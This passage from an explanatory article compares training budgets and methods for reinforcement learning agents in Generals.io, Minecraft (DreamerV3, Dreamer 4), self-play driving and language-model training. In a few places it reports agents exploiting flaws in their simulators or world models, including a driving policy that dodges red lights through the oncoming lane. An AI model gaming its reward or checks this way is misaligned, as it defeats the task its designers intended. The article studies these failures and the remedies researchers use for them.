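To find out how much learning only from wins and losses held the agent back, Straka and colleagues trained four pairs of smaller agents on smaller maps. One agent in each pair also earned a shaped reward when its share of the land and soldiers grew, and lost the same amount when it shrank. Over a whole game, these extra rewards add up to an amount that depends only on the starting position, so they cannot change which strategy is best. OpenAI Five's shaped rewards were not guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged.

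After 24 hours, the agents with shaped rewards led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of their games against the others. After 48 hours, the average lead had fallen to about 90 points. Two of the pairs were level by then, but in the other two the shaped agents still led by 152 and 219 points.

The final agent trained on about 15 times as many frames as these agents had after 48 hours. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to keep shrinking with more training, but they did not continue the comparison that far. Their result shows that shaped rewards were unnecessary for superhuman play in this game. The team had thought that its small compute budget made shaping necessary. In 2025, the version without shaped rewards had become too aggressive and lost 71.9% of its games against the shaped version.

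### Why Dota 2 and StarCraft II would cost more

Training these two agents took little money and computing time, but a lot of experience. The table compares them with Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent, and with one of AlphaStar's main agents. The years of experience are calculated from the number of steps, assuming three seconds a move in Stratego.

| | Generals.io agent | Ataraxos | Rerun | AlphaStar, one main agent |
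|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per game | 730 | 1,300 | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Steps in training | 40 billion | 208 billion | 1.8 trillion | 95 billion |
| Simulated years | 630 | 20,000 | 7,600 | 1,100 |
| Human games first? | No | No | No | Yes |

Ataraxos had more simulated years of practice than Rerun, and the Generals.io agent had more than half as many as an AlphaStar agent. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent were cheap to train mainly because their games are easy to simulate. In the benchmark, one H200 ran Generals.io at about 21 million times human speed, while OpenAI Five's whole fleet of processors ran Dota 2 at an average of about 90,000 times human speed.

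Dota 2 and StarCraft II are also harder to learn than Generals.io. A Generals.io player chooses among at most 4,761 actions per turn, many of them illegal, while AlphaStar had about 10²⁶. Dota 2 games last 27 times as many steps, which makes credit assignment harder. Straka and colleagues describe Generals.io as much lighter and simpler than either game. Its human competition is probably weaker, since it has a few thousand regular players, while Dota 2 and StarCraft II have full-time professionals.

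The costs in the table of Stratego agents and the seven days on four chips also cover only the final training runs. Straka and colleagues report another 2,878 chip-hours for other experiments, not counting earlier development, which is more than four times the 672 chip-hours of the final run.

The results weaken the explanation that the 2019 agents cost so much because their games involved hidden information, bluffing and a single reward at the end of a long game. Those features do not by themselves require human demonstrations, a league or millions of dollars. Sokota and colleagues think that similar agents are now practical for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Their savings and Straka's both depend on such simulators, because 630 years of practice is feasible only if a computer can play it in a week.

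## Minecraft: fewer samples by practising inside a learned model

Programmers who knew every rule wrote the fast simulators for Stratego and Generals.io. An agent can also learn a simulator from its own experience and then practise inside it. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning, and *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990. The agents in the earlier sections were model-free, meaning they trained without a learned simulator.

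In the building and survival game Minecraft, an agent called DreamerV3 started from random weights and learned to find diamonds after about 58 days of play.

### How an agent practises in its own predictions

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, built DreamerV3 from three networks that train together. The world model predicts what will happen, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function. Training repeats five steps:

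1. The agent plays the real game and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. The world model trains on short pieces of this record. It compresses each image into a code, then uses the code and the agent's action to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. It must also be able to rebuild the image from the code, so the code has to keep the important details.
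3. Starting from recorded situations, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts their results for 15 steps. The game itself plays no part in this.
4. The critic estimates the reward beyond those 15 steps, and the policy gradient updates the actor.
5. The improved actor returns to the real game, and its new experience corrects the world model.

Practising inside a learned model saves samples partly because the agent can reuse old experience. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trained on each real step about 32 times, while OpenAI Five gained little from using its data even twice. Data from old games became misleading for OpenAI Five once its play had improved. A world model can still learn from old records because what happens when a pickaxe hits a stone doesn't depend on the agent's skill. The current actor then practises on the model's new predictions.

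The agent also learns from much more than its rewards. Its world model has to reproduce a 64 × 64 pixel image at each step, while most steps bring no reward. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reproduce images.

The price is more computation per real step. If practice starts from every replayed step, the Minecraft run included

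100 million real steps × 32 × 15 ≈ 48 billion imagined steps

or about 76 years of play at the game's speed. That is slightly more than the 40 billion frames that the Generals.io agent played in its simulator. DreamerV3 therefore had decades of practice too, but almost all of it took place inside its own model.

A run took 8.9 days on one A100 graphics chip. At the chip's top speed of 0.312 petaflop/s, this is at most 2.8 petaflop/s-days, or 2.4 trillion operations per real step. Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent, used about 7 billion operations per step but needed 18,000 times as many steps. The games are too different for this comparison to rank the methods, but it shows that the balance between samples and compute can vary. On two simpler tasks, Hafner and colleagues needed fewer real steps when they enlarged the network or trained more on each step.

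### Twelve items on the way to a diamond

Each episode starts in a new, randomly generated world with an empty inventory. The agent must cut a log, make planks and sticks, and build a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. With this pickaxe it can mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. It can then use the stone pickaxe to mine iron ore and the furnace to turn the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine a diamond. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 30 minutes (36,000 steps).

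The agent received +1 the first time it obtained each of these 12 items in an episode. It also received +0.01 for each heart of health it regained and -0.01 for each heart it lost. Eleven of the items are intermediate steps towards the diamond, so the agent did not learn from the diamond alone, although Hafner and colleagues call these rewards sparse.

The intermediate rewards probably mattered a great deal. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 per step gives a horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond, and a reward that far away would be discounted to 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻³², of its value. The agent could learn the early steps because each one soon led to its own reward.

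Hafner and colleagues also changed the game's rules and controls. In the normal game, a player breaks a block by holding down a mouse button, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent that picks among 25 actions at random would hold the button for 400 steps with probability

(1/25)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁶⁰

so the researchers made blocks break within a few steps. The agent could also craft an item with a single action, without moving a mouse through menus. As input it received the contents of its inventory and a record of the items it had already obtained.

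A world model would not have solved the block-breaking problem, because it learns from recorded events and an untrained agent would never have recorded a block breaking. Practice inside a model lets the agent learn more from a rare success, but the agent must first achieve that success in the real game.

### What 58 days of play achieved

All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Hafner and colleagues gave three model-free algorithms the same number of steps, and none found a diamond. The average rewards come from the earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

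| Algorithm | Average reward per episode | Found a diamond? |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | In all ten runs |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | No |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | No |
| PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five | 5.1 | No |

Finding a diamond once is much easier than finding one reliably. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Episodes last up to 30 minutes, so each diamond took up to 125 hours of play on average.

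The game runs at 20 steps a second, so the training experience comes to

100,000,000 ÷ 20 = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

The 2025 DreamerV3 paper puts the agent's training at about 100 days of play, but the paper on its successor lists 1,400 hours, or about 58 days. Scientific American (2025) reports that DreamerV3 needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, but nine days is the wall-clock time of a training run in which 64 copies of the game ran at once.

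The table compares the methods at equal steps, not equal compute. PPO ran about ten times as fast as DreamerV3 where the game was not the bottleneck, so it could have played many more steps on the same chip in the same time. Nobody has shown how well it would have done with those extra steps.

On DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million steps than two model-free agents did after a billion. This suggests that DreamerV3 needs at most a tenth as many samples, although the other agents were not designed for sample efficiency. In Minecraft, OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, practised for 194,000 hours after imitating human play, about 140 times as long as DreamerV3. These two figures are not comparable, because VPT had to craft with a mouse and break blocks at normal speed.

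### Dreamer 4: no practice in the game at all

Even 58 days of trial and error would be too much for a robot that could break something or hurt somebody. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours (106 days) of recorded human play, without having it play the game.

Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the recorded video, and then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, it practised inside its world model, with a penalty similar to AlphaStar's for departing from the imitated policy. It played with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and each test episode lasted an hour. The table shows how often three versions obtained each item in 1,000 episodes.

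| Item | Imitation from random weights | Imitation built on the world model | The same, plus practice in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Learning to predict video accounted for most of the improvement up to the iron pickaxe. Practice in the model helped most with the later items, but the diamond result is based on only seven successful episodes.

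Dreamer 4 did not start from scratch. It learned from human games, with nearly twice as many hours of play as DreamerV3, so it did not have to practise in the game itself. It also received help during the tests from a fixed list of 25 subtasks to complete in order, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds.

Dreamer 4 is also much larger, with two billion parameters. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 TPUs. Dreamer 4's world model produces 21 frames a second on one H100 chip, roughly the speed of the game, while the hand-built Generals.io simulator ran at 42.8 million frames a second on a similar chip. A learned simulator therefore makes sense mainly when nobody can write a fast one and real practice is expensive or dangerous.

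Such a simulator may not need many recordings made specially for it. When Hafner and colleagues hid the players' actions in all but 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as it did with all the actions visible by one measure of image quality, and 85% as well by another. Ordinary web video, which doesn't record key presses, could therefore supply most of a world model's training data.

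### Exploiting mistakes in the model

The policy gradient reinforces any action that earns reward in the model, including actions that succeed only because the model is wrong. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube. The world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grip missed. The agent could therefore succeed in the model with movements that failed in the actual task, and more practice in the same model could not correct this.

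Errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the one before it. If every step had a 1% chance of a serious error, 86% of 15-step predictions would be free of them, but only 5% of 300-step predictions would.

Timor and colleagues derive a limit on how far the agent's total reward in the model can differ from its true total:

difference ≤ (ε_rew + C · ε_dyn) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_rew is the largest error in a predicted reward, ε_dyn is the largest error in a predicted next situation, and γ is the discount factor. C depends on how sharply the predictions and the agent's actions change when the situation changes slightly. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, a reward prediction that is 0.01 too high at every step can inflate the total by 3.3, more than the reward for three Minecraft items. Random errors in the rewards average out over many practice runs, but systematic ones don't. The limit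 held in all 525 of the paper's numerical tests but was usually far too high, with the typical difference only about 1/65 of the limit.

Researchers have several ways to reduce the problem:

- **Keep predictions short.** DreamerV3 predicts only 15 steps ahead and leaves the rest to the critic.
- **Retrain the model on the agent's failures.** In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, this raised success on the hard cube tasks from 66.6% to 84.8% with one world model and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another.
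- **Penalise doubtful predictions.** *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to judge how reliable each imagined attempt is, and lowers the reward for the worst ones.
- **Stay close to human behaviour.** Dreamer 4's penalty keeps the agent near situations that its recordings cover.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined several such measures to train robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. They started many practice runs near the points where the policy tended to fail, so that the model had less to predict. Halfway through, they retrained the model on attempts by the improved policy. They tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and allowed every method that learned from reward up to 2,500 attempts in the simulator for each group of ten tasks.

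| Training | Success after one demonstration per task | Success after all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Plus reward, practising directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| Plus reward, practising in an earlier learned model | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| Plus reward, practising in WoVR's model | 69.5% | 96.0% |

With the same small budget, practice in WoVR's model improved the weaker policy by 29 points, compared with 4 for direct practice. On the longest tasks, the earlier learned model brought no improvement, while WoVR's raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%. But WoVR's model began as a pretrained video generator with five billion parameters, so the 2,500 attempts are only part of the data behind the result.

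Learned simulators now cover software too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes language models that predict what a terminal, a search engine or a phone would show after an agent's action. The team trained them on more than ten million recorded interactions and reports that agents improved more when they practised in both this simulator and real environments than in real environments alone. A simulator can create situations that are rare in practice, such as a search that returns only part of an answer, and stand in for systems where a mistake would be irreversible. The paper does not present lower cost as the main advantage.

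### Is finding a diamond a strategic skill?

Finding a diamond takes about 20 minutes and a dozen interdependent steps in a world the agent has never seen, which requires exploration and some foresight. But people supplied much of the plan by rewarding DreamerV3 for each item and giving Dreamer 4 a list of subtasks. Monsters can kill the player, but no opponent studies the agent's habits and changes tactics to stop it, as opponents do in Dota 2 or Stratego.

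An opponent would also make the world model harder to learn. Stone breaks the same way however well the agent plays, but a person who has lost to a trick may not fall for it again, so old records can become misleading. This does not rule the method out. Timor and colleagues point to earlier work that used a closely related method in board games, where self-play can supply new opponents. Against people, the agent would need fresh records of how they respond to it, which are slow to collect.

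In the Scientific American report, the AI researcher Jeff Clune named killing the Ender Dragon as a bigger target than diamonds. Four AI agents did it 18 months later, as Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, for about $520 at list prices.

These agents were pretrained language models that wrote programs to control their players, so they did not have to learn from reward what a pickaxe is for. Together they played for about 109 hours, compared with DreamerV3's 1,400, but they had easier controls and received text instead of images. The dragon killed them 69 times. It follows a fixed program, so the rules they wrote down after each failed attempt still applied in the next.

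## Driving: practice in simulation for a real-world skill

People on the road react to what a car does. A driver has to merge, give way and guess what others intend, and a mistake can kill someone. Driving is therefore a useful test of whether self-play can teach a skill that matters outside games.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy that researchers at Apple trained for 9,500 simulated years, using no human driving data. The training took less than ten days in their simulator, Gigaflow. Training the policy by trial and error on real roads would be impractical, because a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need nine and a half years to collect as much experience, and the cars would crash constantly at first.

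### Why a policy can fail outside its simulator

Box surfing in hide-and-seek worked only because of a flaw in the simulator, but small inaccuracies can cause problems too. If the simulated car turns exactly as commanded and the real one turns 5% less, a policy that never had to correct its steering in simulation may take every bend too wide.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws some of its own properties at random, such as the grip of the tyres. If ξ stands for these properties and P for the range they come from, training maximises the average reward over all draws:

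J(π) = E over ξ from P [total reward of policy π in a simulator with properties ξ]

When the simulator varies properties such as grip, a trick that works only at one exact level of grip earns little reward on average, so training favours behaviour that works across the range. If the real car's properties also fall within the range, driving it is like driving another simulated variation. But a policy trained to cope with ice may drive too cautiously on dry roads, and learning to handle many variations can take more samples. Designers also can't randomise properties they haven't thought of.

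Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that a little randomisation in training can be essential. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. They then tested the policies in CARLA, a simulator in which cars respond to commands in a more complex way. Policies trained without the hidden factors steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress there.

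In Gigaflow, by contrast, the policy receives the properties of its own vehicle as an input, so it can adjust to them immediately. On a real car, somebody would have to measure those properties.

### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion km on eight chips

Gigaflow simulates 38,400 small worlds at once on eight A100 graphics chips, with up to 150 road users in each. The maps are stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of eight road networks. Road users start at random places and travel to random goals, and one neural network with six million parameters controls them all, from pedestrians to heavy trucks.

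Agents are rewarded for reaching their goal and keeping to their lane, and penalized for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, or accelerating too sharply. Gigaflow randomizes the weight of each reward and penalty for every agent, and shows each agent only its own weights. As a result, some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Careful agents therefore have to learn to cope with reckless ones, even though the same network controls them all.

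A full run covers more than a trillion steps and 1.6 billion km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues estimate the cost at under $5 per million km, so the whole run cost less than $8,000, about as much as Ataraxos, the Stratego agent. Even with the chips at top speed, ten days of training would use 25 petaflop/s-days, a sixth of what Rerun, the second Dota 2 agent, used for its optimisers alone. The figure of 9,500 years adds together the time of every road user, whereas OpenAI counted the time of a Dota 2 game once for all ten heroes.

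Most driving is uneventful, so a filter like the one for Generals.io drops up to 80% of the steps from training.

The rarer skills took by far the most practice. In one test, an obstacle forced several lanes of traffic into one:

| Steps of training | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes |
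| 10 billion | Sometimes merged from the far lane |
| 100 billion | All merged reliably |

A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, took a trillion steps to master.

### How well did it drive?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without training it further, and it beat the previous best system on each. On nuPlan, which builds short scenarios from recorded real-world driving, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with about 92 for the previous best. On Waymax, which uses recordings from Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. The roads in the third benchmark, CARLA, were partly familiar to the policy because Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's.

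In the best-known result, the policy drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. The paper notes that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the policy was tested in Gigaflow itself, with less random noise than in training and every road user set to put safety first, so it was driving among careful copies of itself. The result shows that the policy is consistent over very long distances, but it is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash among people.

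### What broke in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, so they tried to build their own version of Gigaflow's method. They trained two small networks of about 600,000 parameters, each for 8 to 10 days on a single B200 chip. The simpler network collected 630 years of experience in that time. The other, a Transformer, collected only 57 years because it needs more computation per step.

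The two networks scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, while Gigaflow's policy scored 93. The Transformer trained on less than a tenth as much experience as the simpler network but completed more of each route on average (84%, compared with 56%).

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the failures to find out what had gone wrong:

- The policies left the planned route in 45% of scenarios, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way. In 17% they got stuck, for example facing an oncoming car with neither giving way.
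- Of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer, about 84% came from a difference in rules. CARLA penalises a car that has passed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, and the training did not.
- In the other 16%, the policy had found a loophole. The simulator marked a red light as a line across the car's own lane, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane.
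- The training gave no reward for stopping at stop signs. In 62% of the 117 violations they reviewed, the car had no other vehicle to give way to, but in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Part of the gap in scores therefore reflects different rules rather than worse driving, and the Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. The project was also not an exact replication, because its networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, had at most a fifteenth of the experience and never trained on CARLA's maps. It shows how much Gigaflow's results depend on scale and on details of the reward, but it doesn't refute them.

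The policies also developed their own rules of priority. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the side road's yield line changed the outcome only once.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Copies of one policy trained by self-play can settle on driving habits that work among themselves but cause crashes with people. This is a known weakness of self-play outside two-player contests. In Stratego, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but driving is mostly a matter of coordination, where keeping left works as well as keeping right if everyone does the same. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play are in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which is probably not true of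 driving.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) corrected this with very few recordings of human driving. They first trained a network to imitate the recordings, then trained a new policy through self-play with a penalty for differing from that network, much as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar. The reward was only +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics chip.

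The table shows how often the policy caused a collision and how often it left the road in 10,000 new scenarios with replayed human traffic.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
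| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions to a third, and more data brought little further improvement. The crashes also became milder. Without the penalty, 23% of at-fault collisions involved a change of speed above 15 mph, compared with 2% for the best policy with it. The policy took longer to finish a scenario, averaging 64 steps instead of 38, and left the road more often than with self-play alone.

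The thirty-minute figure slightly understates the human contribution, because the starting positions and goals in training also came from Waymo's recordings. The replayed drivers were an imperfect stand-in for people because they couldn't react to the policy. On the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

### Scripted hazards, and whether self-play is needed

A policy trained only with copies of itself may never encounter a jaywalker or a construction site. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds these by script. Its simulator, built at the company Applied Intuition, fills real road maps with traffic cones, crashed cars, parked trucks and pedestrians who step into the road. It also varies each vehicle's size and scales its steering, acceleration and top speed by factors between 0.5 and 1.5.

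The policy started from random weights, used no human driving data and trained on 16 A100 chips. Wu and colleagues don't state the number of steps or the training time. The policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. On InterPlan, a set of 80 rare and difficult situations, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system, a hand-designed planner. InterPlan tests building sites, accidents and jaywalkers, which are much the same hazards the designers had prepared the policy for.

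The policies also transferred well between places. A policy trained only on American cities, where people drive on the right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where they drive on the left, while one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Another policy, trained on five artificial towns, did almost as well across all the test cities as one trained on Waymo's hundreds of thousands of scenes. Wu and colleagues credit the randomisation, although their test varied only the maps. It therefore shows that a large collection of maps was unnecessary, but does not measure how much the randomisation contributed.

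Self-play may matter less with such a mixed population. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that trained as the only learning car among scripted traffic with versions in which up to ten other cars used the same policy. The self-play versions showed no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates. Cornelisse and colleagues, however, found a trade-off. Policies that trained only against replayed human traffic caused fewer collisions in that traffic (0.2–0.3%), but had collisions in 0.8–1.2% of cases when they met copies of themselves.

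Driving is also easier to learn than Dota 2 in one respect, because most mistakes have consequences within seconds. TerraZero's discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second gives a horizon of ten seconds, compared with 14 minutes for OpenAI Five. The shorter horizon probably helps explain why such small networks can learn the task.

### Learning from what a camera can see

All these policies receive exact lists of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, sometimes including objects that a driver could not see. A real car has to work out its surroundings from cameras and other sensors.

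*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving policy called Alberti directly on simple drawn images, in which cars are coloured boxes and lanes are lines. Its input comes from four virtual cameras, each with a resolution of 96 × 54 pixels. Alberti trained for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km. This would take about 11 hours at 1.3 million steps a second, the top speed the team measured for this resolution on 32 H100 chips.

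On the maps it had trained on, Alberti had more collisions than a comparable policy that received full information as lists of objects (6.0% against 3.7%). It also ran many more red lights (5.8% against 0.9%), perhaps because a distant traffic light fills only a few pixels. On road layouts from Waymo's recordings, drawn in the same style, Alberti reached 86% of its goals, compared with 72% for the other policy, and had fewer than half as many collisions.

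Alberti also learned to slow down before blind corners. The policy with full information accelerated when its input showed no car hidden behind the corner. A camera-based policy trained to copy it would learn to accelerate there too, without the information that makes it safe.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, accepted this risk to save samples. They considered their camera policy's network too large to train from reward, so they trained a small teacher on lists of objects for 25 billion steps, then trained the camera policy on the teacher's decisions for another 150 million. In a test, a smaller network reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps when it learned from the teacher than when it learned from reward.

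Rowe and colleagues then adapted the camera policy to real photographs by training it on matched pairs of photographs and drawings. The adapted policy scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate people. It did worse in the most extreme scenarios (21.6 against 32.5), where it often gave way to aggressive cars and got stuck.

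### From the simulator to physical machines

None of these research policies has driven a real car in the published tests, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say theirs needs more work on transfer before anyone can make claims about the physical world. The system closest to real use is SuperDrive, commercial software for self-driving trucks, which PlusAI (2026) reports training with self-play. A separate safety layer checks every planned path for collisions before the truck follows it, so the truck's record would not show how safe the learned policy is by itself.

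Other skills have also transferred from simulation to physical machines, after very different amounts of simulated practice. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a cube, while an ordinary program worked out which face to turn. After about 13,000 simulated years, the hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts that needed 15 turns and in 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a racing drone for 100 million steps, which is about 12 days of flight at 100 decisions a second and took 50 minutes on one workstation. The drone then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

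The hand needed a lot of training because nobody could accurately simulate fingers sliding and pressing on a cube with moving parts. OpenAI made up for this by randomising the simulator over wider and wider ranges, so the policy had to learn to handle many slightly different hands and cubes. A drone is easier to simulate because it touches nothing in flight and a few equations describe most of its motion. The drone's developers measured the remaining errors on real flights and corrected the simulator. Their reward was also simple and immediate, since the drone got more of it the faster it approached the next gate.

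The table puts the budgets side by side. The figures for Alberti and for Rowe and colleagues' teacher assume ten steps a second.

| System | Simulated years | Where its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 9,500 | Simulators, some built from real traffic |
| Tartu policies | 630 and 57 | Simulators, some built from real traffic |
| Self-play with human data | 63 | Simulator with replayed human traffic |
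| TerraZero | Not stated | Simulators built from real traffic |
| Alberti | 160 | Simulators with artificial and real road layouts |
| Rowe and colleagues' teacher | 79 | Its camera policy: benchmarks with real camera images |
| Robot hand | 13,000 | Physical hand |
| Racing drone | 0.03 | Physical drone, against champions |

A simulator has to be accurate in the respects that matter for the task, but it doesn't have to look real. For the drone these were forces and sensor errors, and for driving they include how a car responds to its controls, what its driver can see and how other people behave. Other people's behavior is the hardest to write by hand or measure in advance, which is why half an hour of human driving helped so much.

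Training also needs a reward that a program can compute. A program can easily check whether a car has crashed or reached its goal. Courtesy is harder to check. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a line, although a human observer can usually tell at a glance.

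## Language model agents: reward after pretraining

The agents that killed Minecraft's dragon began as language models, which had learned to predict text before anyone rewarded them for completing tasks. Pretraining gives a model knowledge, much as training on human games did for AlphaStar. Reinforcement learning then makes the model better at tasks whose results a program can check.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

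A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning, each token it writes is an action and a complete attempt at a task is an episode. An attempt can include pages of reasoning, and an agent's attempt also includes the commands it runs and their results. At the end, a checker scores the attempt, for example by comparing the answer with a known one or by running a program's tests.

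The policy-gradient method GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The policy gradient then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

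The group's average reward replaces the value function that OpenAI Five used for comparison. The average is simpler, but it can't show which step of an attempt helped.

### Why pretraining has to come first

Suppose the answer to a question is a single token and the model has random weights. It chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. By the formula for H(p), each attempt provides about 0.00018 bits, or one bit per 5,500 attempts. If the answer is five tokens long, the model succeeds once in 10²⁵ attempts and in practice learns nothing.

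In pretraining, the model sees the correct token instead of having to guess it. A model that guesses uniformly among 100,000 tokens would get log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits from one example. A weak model therefore learns more from seeing answers than from reward.

Pretraining raises the success rate enough for rewards to carry information, as placing the bases close together did for the Generals.io agent. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, sorted mathematics problems by how often a seven-billion-parameter model already solved them. The model succeeded in 30–60% of attempts on the easy set, so each result carries 0.88 to 1 bit of information. On the hard set it succeeded in at most 6.25% of attempts, so each result carries no more than 0.34 bits.

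### One bit per attempt against three bits per token

Even at a good success rate, reward provides very little information for the computation it takes. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares it with pretraining:

| Training | Information per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the very start | At most 16 bits |
| Pretraining, most of the time | About 3 bits |
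| Reward after an attempt of 10,000 tokens | At most 0.0001 bits |
| Reward after an attempt of a million tokens | At most 0.000001 bits |

Ord checks the figure of 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. He estimates that the model has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. The model could therefore store about 3 bits per token.

The attempt lengths are realistic too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem in a mathematics competition, and Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour or two would require a million. Pretraining therefore offers 30,000 times as much information per token as reward in the first case and 3 million times as much in the second. Attempts also take more computing time per token, because a model can process existing text all at once but has to write its own text one token at a time.

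Training on reward clearly works, even though reward carries little information. Ord suggests that this limits the breadth of a model's skills rather than their depth. A model can become extremely good at the tasks it practises but, unlike in pretraining, it won't pick up thousands of unrelated skills along the way.

Another answer is that a bit of reward is much more useful for learning to solve problems than a bit of pretraining text. Most of what a model learns from predicting a web page concerns the page's exact wording, which hardly matters for solving a problem. A reward depends only on success, so a few bits can be enough if the model is already close to the skill. On this view, reward can quickly improve a pretrained model but could never teach a language from scratch. The signal is somewhat less clean than this argument implies, because a reward doesn't show which of the model's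 actions led to success (the credit assignment problem).

The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that reward works best on abilities a model nearly has. Several experiments have tested how close the model must be to having an ability for reward to work.

### One problem, 287,000 attempts

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained model on a single problem. The problem is to find how many photons of a certain light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA, and the answer is 2. They had stronger models write many candidate problems and chose this one because solving it takes an unusually wide range of mathematical skills.

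The table shows the model's average score on tests in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and other subjects.

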